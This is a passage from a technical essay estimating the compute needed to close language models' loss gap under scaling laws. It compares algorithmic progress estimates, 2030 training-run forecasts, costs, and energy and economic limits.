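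The regret bound can allow for the gap being concentrated in a few tokens. If important decisions depend on only 9% of tokens, and the whole gap might lie in those tokens, their average KL divergence could be 11 times the overall gap. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.01 on them would then require an overall gap 11 times smaller than the table's 0.00005 nats. That adds 6.8 orders of magnitude of compute with the published constants and 5.9 with the refit. A separate scaling law for the key tokens could make this worst-case allowance unnecessary, but it would need its own floor and exponent.

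## Allowing for better algorithms and data

The compute requirements above assume that developers keep training models in the same way. But developers keep improving network designs, optimizers and training data, so they can reach a given loss with less compute each year. How much this helps in the long run depends on whether an improvement lowers K or raises γ in the formula gap = K·C^(−γ).

### A lower coefficient or a higher exponent

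K is the coefficient. Suppose better data makes every training token worth s of the old ones. The developer then gets the result that s times the compute would have given before:

gap = K·(sC)^(−γ) = (K·s^(−γ))·C^(−γ)

A better network design that made every parameter worth s of the old ones would have the same effect. Every target would take 1/s of the old compute. On logarithmic axes the line moves but keeps its slope, so the halving factor does not change. For example, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that Muon, a recent optimizer, is 1.4 times as compute-efficient as the usual one at both small and large scales. If γ is 1/6, that shrinks the gap by 5.5% at any compute budget.

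A higher exponent makes the line steeper, so every later halving takes less compute. If the old and new lines meet at some starting gap, then by the time the gap has shrunk by a factor r, the new method saves a factor of

r^(1/γ_old − 1/γ_new)

The table again uses the 10-billion-parameter model with a gap of 0.4 nats. One improvement cuts the compute for every target tenfold. The other raises γ from 1/6 to 1/5 but saves no compute at the start.

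| Halvings | Gap (nats) | Old method (FLOP) | Lower coefficient (FLOP) | Higher exponent (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 1 | 0.200 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²² | 3.8 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 0.100 | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 0.050 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 0.025 | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 2.0 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 5 | 0.0125 | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4.0 × 10²⁹ |

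The saving from the higher exponent doubles with each halving of the loss gap and reaches 32-fold after five halvings. It overtakes the lower coefficient's constant tenfold saving between the third and fourth halvings. A developer who compared the two methods only at the starting scale would choose the lower coefficient, which is the worse choice for a very large run. Even with the higher exponent, five halvings take 34 million times the starting compute.

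### Estimates from past models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data on hundreds of models to estimate how much the compute needed for a given performance fell over time. It estimated a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. The main analysis assumed that a new method reduces compute by the same factor at every scale. A separate test let the scaling exponents change over time, but they barely moved, and the paper concluded that improvement in the exponents had been negligible.

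Newer models also tend to be larger, so a statistical fit has trouble separating the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could lower the estimated progress about tenfold. To look for the 22,000-fold saving by experiment instead, they trained small models with and without individual improvements, such as newer optimizers and ways of normalizing the network's signals, and measured the compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them gives a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements needed only 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the older design that transformers replaced.

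The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a gap of 3.4 nats and 29 times less to reach 2.5 nats, because its loss falls more steeply with compute. At that rate, each halving of the gap multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 19. A transformer without the newer improvements had almost the same slope as a modern one, so those improvements seem to have lowered only the scaling law's coefficient.

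Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed 352-fold, and Chinchilla's more even split between parameters and tokens cuts it another 3.7-fold. Improvements that help equally at every scale contribute only a further 2.6-fold. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

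The total is uncertain because it is extrapolated from small experiments across more than five orders of magnitude of compute. No model had more than 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in the revised paper.

An estimate of the compute needed can easily count the same progress twice. The exponents used to calculate the halving factor come from transformers, so they already include the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Any yearly saving measured from the LSTM includes that advantage again, and the advantage grows with compute even without new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. As compute budgets grow, the efficiency of these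 models rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but does not rise relative to an ordinary transformer, over which they have a constant twofold advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the error as mistaking one algorithm's growing advantage for a series of new algorithms.

If savings depend on scale, better algorithms can't fully substitute for physical compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm brings no further benefit until developers have enough compute to use it.

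### Data and models since 2019

The more recent *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) starts from GPT-2, which was already a transformer. It takes an open model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trains combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that budget, six years of better data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold, and six years of better models reduced it 3.7-fold. These gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. With a halving factor of 64, a 44-fold saving closes slightly less than half the gap.

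However, Patel and Han measured average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, rather than loss. Comparing losses would have been unfair, because a model does better on test text that resembles its training data. But filtering a dataset for educational pages could raise exam scores without making a model much better at predicting ordinary web text, so the 12.0-fold saving can't be used directly in a formula for the loss gap.

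The gain from filtering data may also be smaller for large models. Patel and Han point out that poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs but a large one can spare. Strict filtering would also leave too little text for a large model, which would have to train on the same pages many times. They add that better model designs may have mattered most by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that would not show up in a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

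In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a loss of 3.28 nats on a fixed web dataset in the shortest time. Gundlach estimates that the compute needed for a model like GPT-2 fell about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. Including better data and better use of it would raise this to about 2.2-fold, but that part of the estimate relies on a benchmark rather than loss. For large models, the 1.6-fold figure could be too high, because some of the contest's improvements may work only at small scale, or too low, because the contest can't capture savings that grow with scale.

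### How long a halving takes

If better methods save a factor s every year and physical compute stays the same, then

years per halving = ln(halving factor)/ln s

If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, the savings reach a halving factor of 64 in ln 64/ln 3 = 3.8 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 for the yearly factor, and 3 is a round figure within that range.

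Other recent estimates are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one measure of capability. They used three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute, and attributed the remaining progress to better methods. Their central estimate is a sixfold compute saving each year, but estimates from the three families ranged from no saving to 50-fold. They had too little data to test whether the saving depends on scale. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. That figure includes post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how quickly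 the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls.

| Source | Main measure | Yearly saving | Years per halving, γ = 1/6 | Years per halving, γ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Loss, with fixed data | 1.6× | 8.8 | 14.7 |
| Patel and Han | Benchmarks, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9× | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, relative to an LSTM | 2.1× | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Performance of past language models | 2.8× | 4.0 | 6.7 |
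| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Equivalent performance | 2–6× | 2.3–6.0 | 3.9–10.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmarks | 6× | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI | Capability, including post-training | 10× | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| MIRI | Benchmarks, catching up | 60× | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The estimates of sixfold or more all concern capability, which can rise with almost no change in loss, as it did from GPT-4o to o3. For the loss gap, a yearly compute saving of 1.6 to 3 times is easier to defend. With γ at 1/6, closing 90% of the gap through better methods alone would take 13 to 29 years. The recent rate may be higher, since most of this evidence predates the faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. Growth in physical compute, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts at fivefold a year for the largest language models, would shorten that time further.

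### What fixes the exponent

All these conversions hold γ constant. Whether better methods could raise it depends on why the loss follows a power law, and researchers disagree about that.

Liu and Gore divide the gap into parts due to limited width, depth and training. They argue that different training text, or an ordinary design change, would alter only the coefficients of these parts and leave γ at 1/6. Under their formula, halving the depth coefficient would cut the compute needed for any target to a half, halving the width coefficient would cut it to a quarter, and halving the training coefficient would cut it to an eighth. But each of these is a one-time saving, and the next halving of the gap would still take 64 times the compute.

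Raising γ would require a different mechanism. Liu and Gore's evidence suggests that successive layers in current networks average out one another's errors. They mention that layers could instead refine a prediction smoothly, in which case the depth part of the gap would shrink as the cube of the number of layers. Halving the gap would then take twice the width, 1.26 times the depth and 8 times the tokens. Because parameters grow with width squared times depth, compute would rise by 2² × 1.26 × 8, or about 40-fold, instead of 64-fold.

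The more common explanation is based on how often words, facts and skills appear in the text. A few are very frequent, and a great many are rare. If their frequencies follow a power law and a model learns the frequent ones first, its loss also falls as a power law, with an exponent that depends on how quickly the frequencies drop. On this view, developers might raise the exponent by changing which examples the model sees or, in some versions of the theory, by changing the network.

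Liu and Gore report that the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, which is based on language statistics, predicts a data exponent β between 0.14 and 0.19. If α were still one third, γ would be 0.10 to 0.12, and halving the gap would take roughly 310 to 1,130 times the compute. Liu and Gore accept that these values of β match early training, but argue that the curve steepens later, once the model's predictions become confident. They fitted the exponent for training time freely to four Pythia models and got values between 0.31 and 0.37, close to their own value of one third.

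Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points, where each next step was equally likely to lead to any of roughly 13 neighbours. The loss followed a power law even though neither the network nor the walks contained one. Power laws in the data are therefore not necessary for power laws in the loss, as Liu and Gore also hold. But the average exponents were 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data, far above Liu and Gore's one third. Liu and Gore could reply that their theory covers confident predictions, which are impossible when 13 outcomes are equally likely.

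Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers on text from a series of increasingly simple language models. The model-size exponent changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. So the data a network learns from can affect how fast its loss falls, at least in small models. The learning method matters too. On the random walks, a program that counted how often each step occurred would have a data exponent of 1, compared with the transformers' 0.75. A method as well suited to language might have a steeper curve than transformers do, but nobody knows what it would be.

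### Attempts to steepen the curve

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) tried to beat the power law by choosing which examples to train on. In a large dataset, most new examples add little to what a model has already learned. A developer who could rank examples by difficulty might keep only the hardest ones, and discard a larger share as the dataset grew. For a very simple classifier, they calculated that the error would then fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. Halving the error would take at most a fixed number of extra examples, whereas under a power law the dataset has to grow by a fixed factor.

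This result requires a perfect ranking. With an imperfect one, the curve eventually returns to a power law, because the developer can no longer tell which of the remaining examples are useful. Sorscher and colleagues found faster-than-power-law improvement in image classifiers on three datasets. On ImageNet, the largest, they could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy when they used their own ranking method, which takes little compute. They plotted error against the number of images kept, which leaves out the compute spent on ranking and the much larger supply of images the method needs.

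The experiments do not measure γ for language, and the evidence on text looks more like a lower coefficient. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most of the older datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three.

Other attempts change the network. In a standard transformer, the attention mechanism compares tokens in pairs. *Fast and Simplex* (Roy, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tested 2-simplicial attention, which compares them in threes. The team trained models with 1, 2 and 3.5 billion active parameters and measured their loss on the answers to four benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The new models were no better than standard transformers at 1 billion active parameters, but their losses were 0.5% to 2.3% lower at 3.5 billion. Roy and colleagues calculate that the model-size exponent, α, rose by 7% to 20%.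 If α rose that much from one third and β did not change, the halving factor would fall from 64 to between 45 and 56.

Roy and colleagues' result does not show that γ is higher. Three model sizes are too few to establish that, and the calculation leaves out the floor, so a lower floor could look like a higher exponent. They also compared models trained on the same number of tokens, although comparing tokens in threes takes more computation. The result could still be useful to a developer who is short of text.

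The best evidence for a higher γ comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, who made networks deeper during training. Their model starts with few layers and copies its middle section partway through training. The idea is that a network learns simple patterns first and cannot use all its depth until later, so training it at full depth from the start wastes compute. They tuned each design separately, because reusing the standard transformer's settings could hide the improvement. To reach the same loss, a standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute as the growing model at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and 1.55 times as much at 10²⁰.

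They then trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was slightly below the prediction. They did not train a standard transformer at that scale, so the 1.8-fold advantage they report there depends on an extrapolated curve, as does their projected 2.7-fold advantage at 10²⁵ FLOP. Looping, which reuses the same layers several times, did not raise the exponent by itself, but it helped when text was scarce. With 100 million tokens repeated ten times, adding loops took 2.2 times less compute to match the best loss of a standard-sized approach.

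The growing savings conflict with Liu and Gore's prediction that this sort of change affects only the coefficients. Both could be right if the advantage levels off at a larger scale, which measurements over two orders of magnitude can't rule out. If it keeps growing, the reported savings imply that γ is 4% to 5% higher than for a standard transformer. For a standard γ of 1/6, that would lower the halving factor from 64 to about 54. Over five halvings, the steeper slope would reduce compute by only a further factor of 2.2 to 2.6, compared with 32 in the worked example.

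## Comparing the requirement with compute expected by about 2030

Better methods can supply part of the effective compute needed to close the loss gap, but larger training runs must supply the rest. Recent forecasts put the largest run around 2030 at roughly 1 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 200 to 400 times the largest known run. With γ at 1/6, that increase gives about 1.3 to 1.4 halvings of the gap.

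### The largest runs so far

Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Training costs have grown more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year on Epoch AI's estimate, because each dollar now buys more computation.

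These estimates depend on what companies disclose. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on closed models since early 2025. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) estimates that the largest models of 2026 used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 was probably one of them. If so, Mythos 5 would be an exception among the Claude models of 2026, most of which used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Grok 4 figure is a reasonable starting point and is close to the 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP assumed in the calculations for each target gap.

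Companies already have the hardware for larger runs. Computing capacity is often measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of an Nvidia H100 chip, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If all of it worked on one run for three months at 40% of its peak speed, it would perform

1.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10⁶ seconds = 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

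or about nine times Grok 4's training compute. That alone would halve the gap about half a time.

### How much of a budget goes to pretraining

Scaling laws for the loss describe pretraining, which gets only a small part of a laboratory's compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments and synthetic data. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of the spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

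Research and development also competes with serving users for compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between the two. If final runs still took a tenth of the research half, they took about 5% of the total. Elsewhere, Epoch AI has described AI's power demand as split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference (running finished models). A one-third share for training is hard to reconcile with 5% unless it includes far more than the final runs of released models.

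A final run also includes post-training, which the loss curve does not describe. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training a smaller model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that capability gains increasingly come from post-training, though more compute for initial training still helps. If post-training takes a growing share of each run, pretraining compute will grow more slowly than the total training compute in the forecasts.

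### The 2024 forecast and its four limits

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, published in 2024, examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. The study estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

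| Constraint | Supply available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a US network of sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency limits a run because some operations must wait for others to finish. Processing more text in parallel helps only up to a point, so extra chips eventually stop making a run faster.

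Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint to limit training runs. Its estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips drawing 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 5,000 times as many operations. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed 24-fold, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 GW. All US data centers together were using about 20 GW on average at the time.

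Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of peak speed, all of them together would take a year to perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### Updates from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, lowered the projection slightly, to 10²⁹ FLOP, with the largest runs needing about 10 GW and a cluster costing around $200 billion. The power figure is higher than in the 2024 estimate because it extends the past growth of power use, 2.1-fold a year, whereas the 2024 estimate assumed much longer runs. A separate forecast by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute put the largest runs in 2030 at 4 to 16 GW.

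Other work from Epoch AI gives reasons to expect slower growth. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. A run that takes too long risks being overtaken by a later one with better chips and methods. Larger clusters also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives typical times of one to two years for a cluster like the original Colossus and one to three years for a data center ten times as large.

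Nesov estimated each year's largest pretraining run from the power one company could devote to it, assuming three months of training at 40% of peak speed with 8-bit arithmetic. The last column shows the ideal number of training tokens for each model.

| Year of model | Power for pretraining (GW) | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Ideal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 160 trillion |
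| 2027 | 1 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 350 trillion |
| 2028 | 3 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 900 trillion |
| 2029 | 5 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1,800 trillion |
| 2030 | 7 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 2,000 trillion |
| 2031 | 11 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3,000 trillion |

The 2030 figure matches Epoch AI's, although Nesov reached it from data center plans and chip specifications instead of a trend in past models. Growth averages about 3.9-fold a year from 2026 to 2028 and 2.2-fold a year from 2028 to 2031. An earlier essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, calculated that the raw speed of frontier training systems had been rising 3.55-fold a year.

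Four years of growth from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would give 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP at fivefold a year and 8 × 10²⁸ at 3.55-fold. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, which is how fast Epoch AI finds quarterly sales of AI computing power are growing, the result would be only 2 × 10²⁸. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP is therefore a reasonable central forecast, and 2 × 10²⁹ is a fairly optimistic one.

### The cost of such a run

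Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars with the formula

cost = FLOP/(peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For pretraining, they assume a utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves) of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation and $2.00 per hour, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 400 million chip-hours and costs $0.8 billion. Across their full ranges, the cost is $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion.

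A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would cost 200 times as much, or $160 billion, at the same prices. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Four more years at that rate would cut the cost by a factor of 4.9, to about $33 billion, and 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve that. But buyers do not always get the benefit immediately. Hourly chip rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 because demand was so strong, according to Epoch AI.

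Even $33 billion is two-thirds of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on all its compute in 2026. If final training runs stayed at 5% of a laboratory's compute, a $33 billion run would imply an annual compute budget of about $650 billion. A company could give the run a much larger share, but that would leave less compute for experiments and customers.

The data centers cost far more up front, though a company can use them for many runs. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's 1.1 GW site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates of 1.29 GW and $48.7 billion for the whole Colossus campus. These figures imply about $32 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt, so 6 GW would cost about $190 billion to $230 billion, and 10 GW would cost $320 billion to $380 billion. These amounts are large but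 not unrealistic for an industry whose capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

Laboratories' spending has so far kept pace with the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Revenue has helped pay for this. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and had reportedly approached $45 billion by May. That is close to its annualised compute spending of about $40 billion in the third quarter, so little would be left for other costs unless revenue kept rising or investors made up the difference.

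The leading laboratories can also grow faster than the industry for only a few more years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, a 20% share would double in 2.5 years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the world could add chips. Quadrupling their compute each year would then require total capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

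If spending stopped growing, progress along the loss curve would slow sharply. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that gains in hardware, algorithms and systems must keep offsetting the rising cost of each improvement. With γ at 1/6, halving the gap takes six doublings of compute. Chip performance per dollar currently doubles every 1.7 years, so on a fixed budget, better chips would take about ten years to provide those six doublings.

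### Converting the headroom into halvings

If compute grows by a factor m, the number of times the gap halves is

halvings = log₁₀(m) × γ/0.301

An increase from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is a factor of 400, or 2.6 orders of magnitude. With γ at 1/6, each halving of the gap takes 1.81 orders of magnitude of compute, so the increase gives 2.60/1.81 = 1.44 halvings and shrinks the gap to 37% of its starting size. With 10²⁹ FLOP, the gap shrinks to 41%.

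Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss, by a factor of 1.6 to 3 per year on the most defensible estimates. Over four years, that would add 0.8 to 1.9 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

| Budget in 2030 | Increase in orders of magnitude | Halvings, γ = 0.154 | Halvings, γ = 1/6 | Halvings, γ = 0.178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ FLOP, same methods | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
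| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, same methods | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, methods save 1.6× a year | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, methods save 3× a year | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

In the most favourable case in the table, about 84% of the gap closes by 2030. In the least favourable, 56% does.

Large errors in the compute forecast change the number of halvings only slightly. Doubling the final budget adds γ halvings, or one sixth of a halving in the central case. Moving half the compute of an all-pretraining run to post-training would subtract the same amount. Even the highest power estimate from 2024, 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, would give only 2.0 halvings without better methods. The starting point also has a modest effect. Starting from Nesov's estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2026, reaching 10²⁹ FLOP gives 1.0 halving, compared with 1.3 starting from Grok 4.

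Developers may run out of text before they run out of compute. With β at 1/3, each halving of the gap takes 8 times as many tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 41 trillion tokens, so the first halving takes about 330 trillion and the second 2,600 trillion. Epoch AI estimates the stock of public human-written text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, which may be enough for the first halving but not for the second. Nesov assumes only 200 trillion unique tokens, about half of them text. He expects a model in 2030 to train on its data about three times and have about three times the ideal number of active parameters, which would lose some of the benefit of the extra compute. Images, audio and video could increase the stock of public data tenfold or more, but unless they helped the model predict text, they would not reduce a gap measured on text. The halvings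 in the table depend on developers finding enough useful data.

### Which targets are within reach

The table compares the budgets with the requirements for an "effectively optimal" model. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would increase compute by 2.5 orders of magnitude over the starting point of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if methods stay the same, or effectively by 4.4 orders if better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year.

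| Target | Orders needed, published constants | Orders needed, refit | Within 2.5 orders? | Within 4.4 orders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge needs 100 tokens | 2.9 | 1.0 | Refit only | Yes |
| Gap is 1% of the total loss | 4.5 | 2.2 | Refit only | Refit only |
| Gap is 0.01 nats | 6.0 | 3.7 | No | Refit only |
| Guaranteed regret of at most 0.1 | 8.0 | 5.4 | No | No |
| Close 90% of the remaining gap | 6.5 | 5.6 | No | No |
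| Direct Approach, middle values | 8.3 | 5.7 | No | No |
| Ideal judge needs 1,000 tokens | 9.4 | 6.7 | No | No |
| Ideal judge needs 10,000 tokens | 15.9 | 12.3 | No | No |
| Guaranteed regret of at most 0.01 | 21.0 | 16.7 | No | No |

Under the refit, which matches the Chinchilla data better, the largest runs of 2030 could bring the gap below 1% of the loss. That would probably not make a model effectively optimal, since an ideal judge could still identify its writing within a few hundred tokens.

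These comparisons may be too pessimistic, because the starting gaps come from the Chinchilla formula, which describes 2022 training methods. Counting a threefold yearly saving from 2022 instead of 2026 raises the total to 6.3 orders of magnitude. Under the refit, that is enough for the Direct Approach's middle values and a guaranteed regret of 0.1, but not for the 1,000-token judge. Under the published constants, it is enough for a gap of 0.01 nats but for none of the stricter targets. With a 1.6-fold yearly saving, the total is 4.2 orders of magnitude, and nothing in the table's last column changes.

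Savings made before 2026 do not count towards closing 90% of today's gap, because today's gap already reflects them. Even with an exponent of 0.20, the most favourable in the plausible range, closing 90% of the gap would require 5 orders of magnitude, while the best case in 2030 provides about 4.5. With an exponent of 0.10, it would require 10 orders of magnitude, and the best case in 2030 would close only about 65% of the gap.

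## Comparing the requirement with the limits of energy and the world economy

Forecasts for 2030 depend on how fast companies can build power plants, chip factories and data centers. Even without those bottlenecks, the size of the world economy and the supply of energy would limit a training run. With γ at 1/6, spending 1% of world output on a single run would halve the loss gap 1.7 times. Running the most efficient conventional chips thought possible for a year on all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would halve it about seven times.

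These calculations, like those for the effective optimality targets, start from a training run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

### One percent of world output

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $126.3 trillion in 2026. One percent of that is $1.26 trillion, more than the AI industry's annual capital spending, which was approaching $1 trillion.

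Rental prices show how much compute this would buy. Customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At 40% of the chip's peak speed, a dollar buys

(9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600)/2.74 = 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

and $1.26 trillion buys 6.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Buying the chips gives a similar answer. At the average price that Epoch AI reports for late 2025, $1.26 trillion of chips would perform about 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP in a year, though this leaves out the cost of servers, buildings and electricity.

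The IMF projects world output of $158.4 trillion in 2031. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has been rising 45% a year before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, it would grow 6.4-fold in five years, and 1% of 2031 output would buy 5.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. But rental prices don't always follow this trend. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour in October 2026, and its price for the newer B300 by 21%.

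At 2026 prices, 1% of world output would buy only about three times the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the more optimistic forecast for 2030. If γ is 1/6, that increase would add 0.3 halvings of the loss gap. Spending all of world output would add another 1.1.

### A year of the world's electricity

The world generates roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or about 10²⁰ joules. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, gives the H100's peak efficiency as 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers. Real training runs fall short of the peak, but newer chips are more efficient, so 10¹² is a reasonable round figure:

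10²⁰ J × 10¹² FLOP/J = 10³² FLOP

That is 5.2 orders of magnitude above the starting run, or 2.9 halvings with γ at 1/6.

At 2026 prices, renting the compute for this run would cost about $190 trillion, or one and a half times annual world output. Using all that electricity would take about 4.5 billion H100s at 700 watts each, while the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s.

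### The efficiency limit of conventional chips

Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) circuits, which represent each bit as an electric charge and lose most of the stored energy as heat whenever the bit changes. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips could become. They added the energy used by transistors to the energy used by the wires between them:

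energy per operation = Q·N + c·ℓ·N·V²

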